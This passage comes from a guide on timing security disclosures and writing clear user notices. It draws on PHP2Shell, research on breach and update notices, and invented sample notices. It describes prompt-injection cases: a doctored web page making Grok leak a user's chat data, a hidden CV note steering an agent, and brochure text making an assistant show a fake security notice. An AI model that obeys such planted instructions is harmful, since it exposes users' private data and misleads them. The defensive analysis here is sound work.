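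This was a good notice for people who knew how to act on it. A team could arrange for somebody to be at work at 14:00. Laravel, which hosts PHP applications, told its customers that they might have to redeploy their apps and promised another email when the repaired versions were ready. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments went further and took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

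InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other operators who fared worse, trying to work out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the repaired package and how to confirm they had it. The warning could have included instructions for finding an installed copy and its version number. These would have given attackers no new information and let operators work through much of their confusion the day before, while they still had time.

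Temporary protection was a harder problem, because advice to switch off a particular function shows attackers where to look. PHP's warning offered no temporary protection. Tsai quotes unofficial suggestions for settings that would reduce the risk, and a core developer who replied that upgrading was the only protection and wrote, "I sadly know too much." While the details were secret, it was reasonable to say nothing about such settings. Once other people were publishing their guesses, administrators had to choose between an untested change and no protection. An official list of which settings helped and which didn't might then have been worth more than the remaining secrecy.

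Whittaker concludes that coordinated disclosure worked, because the biggest hosting companies got the fixes before the public did and the expected wave of break-ins never came. He adds that the flaws were hard to exploit and that "we got lucky". Both may be true, which makes it difficult to say how much the secrecy contributed. The same leak with a flaw that was easier to exploit would have been a much better test of secrecy, but would also have done much more harm. One explanation Tsai quotes is that the attack worked well on an isolated test machine but poorly on a busy website, where other visitors' requests kept disturbing it. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the security industry had overreacted.

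The October notice also needed a follow-up. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's 19 November release corrected an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Administrators who had updated within minutes in October had to update again, and those who considered the matter closed needed a new message telling them to do so.

Another PHP flaw became public on 23 October, two days after the emergency release. It was still awaiting a fix on 19 November, when *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) appeared. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026), which appears to describe the same flaw, reported that it wouldn't get an emergency patch. Attackers could therefore read about the flaw for nearly four weeks while administrators had no fix for it.

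### Grok, a weakness with no fix

Grok's users were in a similar position in the summer of 2026, though for most of that time they didn't know it. *Grok chat history leak* (2026), by Adversa AI, a company that sells security for AI systems, describes how a doctored web page could make Grok send a user's data to an outsider. The user only had to ask Grok to summarize the page, and saw no warning.

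According to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026), Adversa AI reported this attack to xAI on 3 June and sent reminders on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa AI published its findings the next day. In Adversa AI's account, xAI acknowledged the report but issued no patch, CVE number or advisory. The attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%, but even 20% is serious when the attack exposes a private conversation.

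The case for secrecy is strongest here because nobody can install a fix. A public description helps attackers at once, but it helps users only if they can take precautions themselves. xAI could reasonably have stayed quiet about the method for a few weeks while it worked on a repair.

It could still have given users a warning that didn't reveal the method:

- **The effect.** A web page could make Grok send an outsider the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and conversation.
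- **A precaution.** Don't ask Grok to open an unfamiliar page in a chat that contains anything private. Start a new chat for it.
- **The limits of the precaution.** A new chat would still expose the name and location, and a doctored page may look perfectly normal.
- **The next update.** A date on which xAI would report progress, even if it had no fix by then.

The right precaution depends on which chats a web page could reach, and the public accounts leave this unclear. Adversa AI's summary refers to "full Grok chat histories", while The AI Downside describes the theft of the current conversation. If a page could reach only the current conversation, starting a new chat would have protected most of what mattered. If it could reach older chats, users would have needed to delete those or stop using Grok to read web pages. xAI was in the best position to say which was true.

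The warning would have confirmed to attackers that Grok was open to this kind of leak. But similar leaks had been public for years, and many attackers would have tried Grok anyway. xAI could also have given the precaution as general advice in June, without mentioning a particular report, and added the specific warning when the repair took longer than expected. By the time Adversa AI sent its second reminder, xAI had much less reason to wait.

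Adversa AI withheld the working attack text but explained the technique step by step, so that defenders could build ways to detect it. That explanation also helps skilled attackers, and the company gains publicity from it. After eleven weeks without a fix, publishing was still defensible, but Adversa's advice was mainly for people who build and monitor AI agents. Ordinary users had to rely on reports such as Paganini's *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (2026), which appeared three days later.

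Google needed to respond differently to the same technique. It made Gemini produce content that the model normally refuses, and Adversa AI didn't report any theft of users' data. Its success rate against Gemini had fallen sharply since June, though Google hadn't completely fixed the weakness. The attack didn't put Gemini users' letters or passwords at risk, so telling them about it in June would have achieved little.

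The weaknesses in Muse, Meta's personal agent, became public in November 2026, after the fixes were in place. When the fix comes first, publication no longer gives attackers a way in, and users mainly need to review what happened before it. A Grok user in August, by contrast, needed to change what they were doing that day.

### Publishing in stages

A company can immediately tell users how a security update affects them and what they need to do, then publish the technical detail after a stated delay. The first notice should include the publication date for the detail, so that security staff know to expect it and the company can't quietly drop the matter.

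| Situation | Tell users now | Hold back | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side fix complete | What was at risk, between which dates, and what to check | The steps of the attack | The provider has tested variations and warned makers of similar products |
| Software to install | How to find the affected version, how to update, and how urgent it is | Working attack code, and any explanation the patch doesn't give away | Users have had a fair chance to update, or attackers already have the detail |
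| Guardrail still in use | What became stricter, what it may interrupt, and how to appeal | Thresholds, exact rules and known gaps | The company replaces the guardrail |
| No fix yet | The possible harm, a precaution and the date of the next update | How the attack works | A fix is ready, or an agreed deadline passes |

Suppose a researcher tells the document assistant's maker that a doctored brochure can make the assistant email private letters to a stranger. The company switches off outgoing email the same day and tells users why, when the risk began, and how to check their sent messages. It promises a technical report in three weeks, and meanwhile looks for other ways the attack could work and alerts the model's developer. If another researcher publishes the trick after five days, the company releases its report early, because withholding the details no longer keeps them from attackers.

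A stated delay also puts pressure on the people fixing a flaw. PHP's developers had known about one of the two flaws since 2024, but they disagreed about how to fix it, and work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation called this "a structural failure" and blamed slow decisions and a shortage of staff. A deadline wouldn't have added staff, but it might have forced the developers to choose between the competing fixes.

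### Who should set the delay

The developer knows most about the repair, but it also benefits from silence because it avoids bad publicity and awkward questions from customers. The researcher wants recognition and may want to publish too soon. When the developer accepts the report, the two should agree on a publication date that neither can change alone. If they can't agree, a national cybersecurity team could decide, since it has no product to protect. Anthropic's timetable for flaws it finds in other companies' software could serve as a default. A developer that wants longer should have to explain what it will do with the extra time.

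The date also needs exceptions that everyone understands in advance. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he released the repaired copies early because the flaw had been easy to find, much was already public, and other vendors had confirmed attacks. He said the disclosure guidelines allowed this. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had reported only probing and attempts to exploit the flaw. Lorenc also says he notified the group immediately, but Adermann says the PHP team heard nothing.

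Barnes sides with PHP, arguing that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ends at the first probe isn't an embargo. He is right about who should decide, because Chainguard gained its users about six hours but disadvantaged distributors who were still preparing their fixes. He is less convincing about the danger, since Amazon's records show attempts from several apparent attackers that same night, though nobody knows whether they would have worked.

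The phrase "evidence of active exploitation" in PHP's warning could be read both ways. An agreement could instead require the fix to be released early if a named coordinator confirms either a successful attack or a public description good enough to reproduce one. It could also require the coordinator to tell every participant at the same time.

None of these people should be able to delay the first notice once a fix is live or users can take a useful precaution. A confidentiality agreement with the model's developer may prevent an operator from explaining the attack to its customers, but it should still allow the operator to tell them that their mailbox was at risk and how to disconnect it.

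## Writing a notice people understand and act on

A timely notice does little good if its readers can't tell whether it concerns them or what to do about it. Researchers have studied this problem for years, but most of their evidence comes from data breaches, ordinary software updates and badly configured servers. Newer studies of AI users cover related questions, but none tests a notice about a security update. Applying this research to AI systems therefore involves some guesswork.

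### Long letters and hedged risks

In *You 'Might' Be Affected* (2019), Zou, Danino and colleagues analysed 161 data-breach notices that companies sent to US consumers in the first half of 2018. A standard formula based on word and sentence length rated 97% of them difficult or fairly difficult to read. The median notice was 1,575 words long, which takes about six minutes to read, and recommended eight actions. The best advice was often hard to find. For example, 73% of the notices listed a credit freeze, which helps stop criminals from borrowing in the victim's name, among many other options in an appendix.

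A notice about an AI system should open with the most important action for the user to take. For someone whose assistant could have leaked their emails, that might be disconnecting the mailbox or changing a password. The explanation of prompt injection can come afterwards. If there are several actions, the company should number them in order of urgency and explain why the first is the most urgent.

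Companies used hedges such as "may have" in 70% of the notices, and in 40% they said they had no evidence of misuse. Sometimes a company doesn't know what happened, but "your data may have been affected" confuses whether the reader was exposed with whether anyone took advantage of it. The company can usually answer the first question, so it could write, "Your assistant had this flaw from 3 March to 14 May. We don't know whether anyone used it to read your email."

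Zou and colleagues argue that, when in doubt, a company should overstate a risk rather than understate it, since most precautions are free. They also recognise that people who receive alarming notices and never come to harm may stop paying attention. Losing their attention seems the bigger danger for AI products, whose defences change all the time, so describing the uncertainty exactly is probably better than exaggerating.

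Of the notices with headings, 94% used the wording and order that California's breach law requires, from "What Happened" to "For More Information". The notices all came from Maryland's records, so California's template had evidently spread well beyond the state. AI companies could agree on similar headings so that people who use several assistants would learn where to look.

The study examined the text of the notices and did not measure what readers did. Zou and colleagues cite other evidence that many people do nothing. In a 2014 survey, 32% of respondents said they ignored breach notices, and ten days after the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, fewer than 1% of people had frozen their credit. Clearer writing may lead more people to act, but it is unlikely to persuade everyone.

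### How one bad update spoils the next

Memories of earlier updates also affect how people respond to a notice. For *Betrayed by Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed 37 graduate students who used Windows and had no technical training. Several had installed a new version of iTunes, Apple's music program, and found the screen rearranged. Another was so angry when an update stopped her from managing her old iPod that she began refusing every iTunes update. None of them connected iTunes with security, although an earlier release had fixed 163 vulnerabilities.

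Java, which runs in the background for other programs, released four security updates in six weeks, and people who didn't know what it did saw only repeated interruptions. Vaniea and colleagues recommend separating security updates from new features, but say this will help only if users can tell the two apart.

Customers of a hosted AI system can't refuse a server-side fix, but they can turn off an optional safeguard, keep their software on an old snapshot, or stop reading the company's messages. A company that tightens a filter on the day it launches a new voice should announce the two separately, with the filter first. If one retraining run changed both security and behaviour, the company should say so, because customers will see the change in behaviour however the notice describes it.

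The wording of update messages matters too. In 2015, researchers showed 155 university students and staff 14 real messages, 13 about updates and one about a virus, and asked what they liked and disliked. The messages people criticised as too technical were usually the ones they found confusing (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match) and annoying (0.64). Messages that explained why the update mattered were less confusing and less annoying. Fourteen messages are too few for precise figures, and a correlation doesn't prove that plainer wording would have changed the ratings. But the participants' comments fit these results. They wanted to know what the update would do to their computer and what would happen if they ignored it.

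*Transferring Update Behavior from Smartphones to Smart Consumer Devices* (2021) suggests calling updates for such devices "maintenance", so that people don't expect new features. The name would suit an AI security fix that nobody will notice, but it would be misleading for a stricter filter, because someone who reads "maintenance" won't connect it with the assistant suddenly refusing to open a contract.

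To limit interruptions, a company could send immediate notices only when users have something to do or will notice a change in how the system works. Other updates can go in the changelog and a monthly summary.

### Which notices lead to repairs

In the best experiment on whether security notices lead to repairs, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016, *You've Got Vulnerability*) notified thousands of organisations about industrial equipment exposed to the internet, gaps in firewalls, and servers that attackers could use to flood other sites with traffic. They randomly varied the notices' recipient, level of detail and language, then scanned the machines to see who had fixed the problems.

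Writing directly to the organisation worked best. Two days after a detailed email about firewall gaps, 9.8% of contacts had fixed at least one machine, compared with 3.1% when the researchers went through national cybersecurity teams and 1.4% when they asked the US team to pass the news on. After two weeks, organisations that got the detailed email were 2.4 times as likely to have acted as those that got no notice, and three times as likely for industrial equipment. Notices about the third problem made no measurable difference, perhaps because those operators had already ignored earlier warnings.

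These results are a warning for AI companies, which often rely on a developer to tell an operator and the operator to tell everyone else. A developer can't email the office worker directly, but it can give the software company a finished paragraph to forward, which would remove one reason for delay.

Even the best approach got no more than 18% of contacts to fix anything, and most of those who acted left some machines unrepaired. Detailed emails seemed to work better than short ones, although the difference could have been due to chance. Only about 17% of people who received a short email with a link opened the page, so the essential instructions belong in the message itself.

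A month later, the researchers sent a second email to some of the contacts who had done nothing, but it had no effect. Li, Durumeric and colleagues suspect that these contacts were the wrong people or had decided not to act. An operator whose first message fails should therefore try a different person or channel before sending the same text again.

Notices often never arrive. In another 2016 campaign, only 2,064 of 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites (5.8%) reached anyone. When a site's owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025) reviewed 15 publications on large campaigns in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* and found that email is still the usual way to reach many people at once, despite wrong addresses and low delivery rates. AI operators have an advantage because their users sign in and will see a message in the app.

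A stronger measure is to cut off whatever is at risk until the person responds. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied networks that quarantine a vulnerable device until its owner repairs it. For the document assistant, this would mean disconnecting everyone's mailbox and letting each user reconnect it after reading two sentences about the flaw. Disconnecting mailboxes is much more certain to get attention than a banner, but it stops people's work, so it suits only serious risks.

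### Studies of AI users

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts and found that they overwhelmingly wanted transparency. But people who want a record to exist may not read it, so the survey is stronger evidence for publishing prompt changes than for sending everyone a message about each one.

Unexplained changes can also damage trust. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) examined people who have relationships with AI companions. Reactions to model changes and ways of coping with them made up 33.4% of the Reddit discussions it analysed, and the posts about changes were markedly more negative than the rest. These users are more attached to a particular model than most office workers are, but anyone who doesn't know why a guardrail was added has little reason to respect it and may try to bypass a filter that protects their own data.

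*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the situation of the worker with the doctored brochure. The researchers gave 303 people realistic tasks with an AI agent and secretly arranged for the agent to mislead them. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden note in a CV influenced the agent's advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident they could spot AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some of the tasks.

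A notice that asks users to "watch for unusual behaviour" is nearly useless unless the operator also tells them where to look and what they might find.

Li, Dai and colleagues also found that security warnings often made people trust the agent more, because they took the warning as a sign of openness. A notice that only announces "new protections" could have the same effect and make users less careful. The warnings that worked interrupted people and gave them something easy to check. For example, users can check the eleven emails the assistant sent during the affected week in two minutes if the notice has a button that opens them, while a general request to "review your recent activity" takes an afternoon.

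People often ignore security messages that interrupt them at the wrong moment. Slashdot's *People Ignore Software Security Warnings Up To 90% of the Time* summarises research by Brigham Young University and Google Chrome engineers, which found that up to 90% of people disregarded messages that appeared while they were busy with something else. For example, 74% ignored one that appeared as they were about to close a web page.

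The two findings are compatible if the interruption comes just before the risky step. The document assistant could show its warning when the worker next uploads a file or connects a mailbox and is already thinking about the subject. If waiting until then is too dangerous, the operator should disable the feature immediately and explain afterwards.

### Choosing the channel

End-users are easiest to reach inside the product, but an in-app message disappears once they dismiss it. The app should keep a copy under a heading such as "Security notices", and the operator should email people who haven't signed in since the change. If journalists have named the flaw, the notice should mention the name once so that readers who have heard about it can tell whether this is the same event. Zou and colleagues cite a survey in which 44% of people had heard about a breach before the company wrote to them.

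Administrators need to know which of their users and systems need attention. Azure Service Health, the part of Microsoft's cloud platform that reports problems to customers, has a good format for this. The title of a notice about a vulnerability typically begins with "Action Required". The text gives the severity and the affected services, then explains what to do and ends with links for getting help. A separate tab lists the customer's own affected resources where Microsoft can identify them.

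Microsoft sends these notices only to customers who have a vulnerable resource or need to act. If it can't identify them exactly, it writes to an approximate group and aims to include instructions for checking whether they are affected. This is better than writing to everyone or to nobody. But customers have to set up email or text alerts themselves, and if they don't, the notice appears only in a portal that a small company may not open for weeks.

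An October 2025 message to Microsoft 365 administrators shows a useful layout for announcing changes that don't require a repair. In it, Microsoft (2025) said it would start logging what administrators do with Copilot agents, such as deploying or removing them. The message has headings for when the change will happen, how it affects the organisation and how to prepare. A table lists the month when logging of each action begins, and a set of questions and answers covers compliance.

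The message has two gaps that would be unacceptable in a security notice. It leaves out whether the same actions left any record before the rollout, which an investigator would need to know. When Microsoft revised the message on 28 October, the note at the top read only, "We have updated the content." An administrator who had read the first version would have to compare the two line by line to find the changes. A revised notice should identify what changed, such as a new date or a longer list of affected products.

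Security teams at large organisations can't read every advisory for hundreds of products, so they need a version that software can process. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard from the industry body OASIS, provides one. A CSAF advisory is a structured text file with three main parts. The example here is invented.

| Part of the file | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
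| Document | Title, publisher, dates and list of revisions | "Example-7B follows hidden instructions", revised 4 June |
| Product tree | Products, versions and identifiers such as file hashes | Example-7B 1.2 and 1.3, with the hash of each weights file |
| Vulnerabilities | Identifier, severity, status of each version and remedies | 1.2 affected; 1.3 fixed; converted copies under investigation; upgrade or disconnect email |

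The customer's software compares the product tree in a CSAF file with a list of what the customer runs and alerts somebody if there is a match. The supplier can use its own identifier instead of a CVE number, so the format is useful for the many AI fixes that will never get one. It can't help a company that keeps no list of its models. A hosted service without version numbers will have to describe the affected period in words, which a person still has to read.

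### Three sample notices

Many changelogs contain an entry like this invented one: "Improved safety and stability." It could describe almost any change, so readers can't tell whether they need to do anything. The three notices below show what the document assistant's maker, or the developer of an open-weight model, might write instead. Their names, dates and figures are also invented.

The first is an in-app message about images that the company has switched off.

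> **Change any password that was in your files or email.** You used the assistant between 3 March and 14 May. If you gave it a document from outside your organisation, hidden text in that document could have made the assistant send your private information to a stranger. We can't tell from our records whether this happened. The information could have been sent through images in the assistant's answers, so we turned those images off on 14 May. You can still see a document's pictures by opening the original file. We'll write again by 15 June about whether images will return.

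The title is an instruction because some people will read nothing else. The company knows who used the assistant, but only the reader knows whether they gave it a document from outside. The notice therefore includes both "You used the assistant" and "if you gave it a document from outside", so each reader can work out whether the warning applies. It uses "could" because the company is uncertain, and the next sentence explains why the company can't resolve that uncertainty. It leaves out "prompt injection" because the term wouldn't help anyone change a password. The missing images come second because they are an inconvenience, while a stolen password may still be in use.

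The second notice concerns a stricter filter. Nobody's data was at risk, so the tone is calmer.

> **If the assistant rejects a safe document, you can select "Ask for a review"**
>
> Since 3 June, the assistant has checked documents more strictly for hidden instructions. You don't need to change any settings. In our tests, the new check rejected 3 in every 100 harmless documents, up from 1. It is most likely to reject tenancy agreements and other contracts. Our staff will answer your review request within two working days, and you can still open and search the document yourself.

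"More strictly" is more honest than "better" because the change has a drawback, which the next paragraph quantifies. "3 in every 100" is easier to picture than "a false-positive rate of 3%". Naming tenancy agreements lets the worker connect this notice with the refusal they saw on Tuesday. The notice doesn't reveal how suspicious a document must look before the filter blocks it.

The third is the opening of a release note for new open weights, written for programmers and security staff.

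> **Replace Example-7B 1.2, and any copy made from it, with version 1.3**
>
> In our tests, version 1.2 followed hidden instructions in 31 of 100 documents. Version 1.3 followed them in 12, so it still needs a person's approval before it sends email or deletes files. This release changes only the weights. Version 1.3 answers about 10% more slowly and refuses slightly more harmless requests (4 in 100, up from 2). If you can't upgrade yet, disconnect version 1.2 from email and private files. Advisory EX-2026-04 lists the file hashes, test settings and converted copies we know about.

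The title includes "any copy made from it" because people who downloaded a compressed version from somebody else might not realize that a notice about the original applies to them. The note lists the remaining failures straight after the improvement so that nobody takes "replace" to mean that version 1.3 is safe. Engineers can tell from "This release changes only the weights" that they can keep their own chat template. The full release note would contain much more, but a reader who stopped here could already protect a system.

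### Accessibility and translation

Some users will hear a notice instead of seeing it, so the app should mark the banner as an alert that screen readers announce. The message should stay until the user closes it, because a slow reader or someone using a switch instead of a mouse may need several minutes. Links should describe their purpose ("Disconnect your mailbox") rather than read "click here", since many screen-reader users move from link to link. If the company has turned images off for security, it can include a line of text explaining this where the assistant used to show an image.

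In the server experiment, Li, Durumeric and colleagues sent some German and Dutch organisations a warning in their own language and others the same warning in English. The English version led to more repairs. Some recipients later said the translated message had looked like spam because it came from an American university. But each group had only about 30 to 70 contacts, and the readers were network specialists. An office worker who uses the assistant in German should still get the notice in German.

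Translators need to see the app as well as the text. If the German notice translates "Ask for a review" differently from the button in the German app, readers may not find the button. Translators also need to know which uncertainties are deliberate, or they might turn a careful "we don't know whether" into a vague "possibly". Dates should have the month written out, because 3/6 is 3 June in Britain and 6 March in the United States.

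### Fake notices

A notice that tells people to act quickly to protect their account can look like phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords. After any well-known incident, they can copy the company's real notice and change the link.

The company can make phishing harder by never asking for a password or code in a notice and never linking to a sign-in page. The email can instead tell people to open the app as usual and look under "Security notices", where they will find the same text. A public page with every genuine notice lets suspicious readers check the one they received, and an employer's IT staff can direct employees to it.

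Personal details can show that a notice is real. Zou and colleagues found that a few companies included details such as the last digits of the customer's card, but they note that this creates a risk if the letter reaches the wrong person. A harmless detail, such as the month the user connected their mailbox, may be a reasonable compromise.

With AI assistants, an attacker may be able to make the assistant itself deliver a fake notice. Hidden text in a brochure could make it tell a worker, "A security update requires you to reconnect your mailbox here." The worker has good reason to trust the app and might well follow the instruction. Genuine notices should therefore appear in a part of the screen that the model can't write to, and the company should tell users in advance that the assistant never announces security updates in the chat.

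### Testing a notice

Before sending a notice, an operator can show it to a few people who didn't help write it. After they have read it once, at normal speed, it can take the text away and ask:

1. Does this concern you? How do you know?
2. What should you do first?
3. What could happen if you did nothing?
4. Is the problem completely solved?

Test readers should answer in their own words, since multiple-choice answers give hints. If three out of ten think the filter notice means someone has stolen their data, the operator should rewrite the notice. Ten readers are enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding, but not to measure how common it is. In an emergency, testing the notice on even two colleagues from another department is better than not testing it.

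Asking people what they would do is less reliable than measuring what they do. *Asking for a Friend* (2018) compared survey answers about 11 software-update messages with measurements of how real users had responded. An operator can measure responses to its own notices by counting how many people disconnect a mailbox or install a new version.

The response rate should be calculated from everyone affected, not just those who saw the notice. Suppose a flaw affected 10,000 people, 6,000 saw the notice and 1,500 disconnected their mailboxes. The company could report a 25% success rate among those who saw the notice, but 85% of the people at risk haven't acted. The company needs to reach the 4,000 who never saw the notice through another channel. The 4,500 who saw it and did nothing may need clearer wording, or may have had a good reason to keep their mailboxes connected.

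Some of the 1,500 might have disconnected their mailboxes anyway. Researchers normally check this by leaving one group without a notice, but an operator shouldn't withhold a notice from people at risk. Because the firewall gaps were about to become public, Li, Durumeric and colleagues instead used the repair rate from the 25 days before their emails as the comparison. An operator can do the same, and can also send two versions of a notice, both with the full instructions, to randomly chosen halves of its users. If 15% of people act on one version and 18% on the other, the difference is very unlikely to be chance with 5,000 people in each half, but could easily be chance with 100.

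Support requests are harder to interpret, because their number may rise when a notice is confusing or when it has succeeded in making people check their accounts. In the server experiment, 23 organisations wrote back for more information. Fifteen had received the short message without a link, and only three had received the detailed one. Sorting requests by question helps, because if many users ask the same thing, the answer belongs in the notice, and the operator can add it the same day.

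Public reviews and forum posts can reveal problems that users don't report to support. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matched reviews of the chatbot app Character AI to the version in use at the time, to compare ratings and complaints across versions. A server-side change may not alter the app's version number, so an operator would have to match reviews to the date of the change instead. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which studied reactions to new models on Reddit, advises providers to keep monitoring after a release because opinions continue to change. A filter may also cause no complaints in June but many in September, when students start uploading their tenancy agreements.
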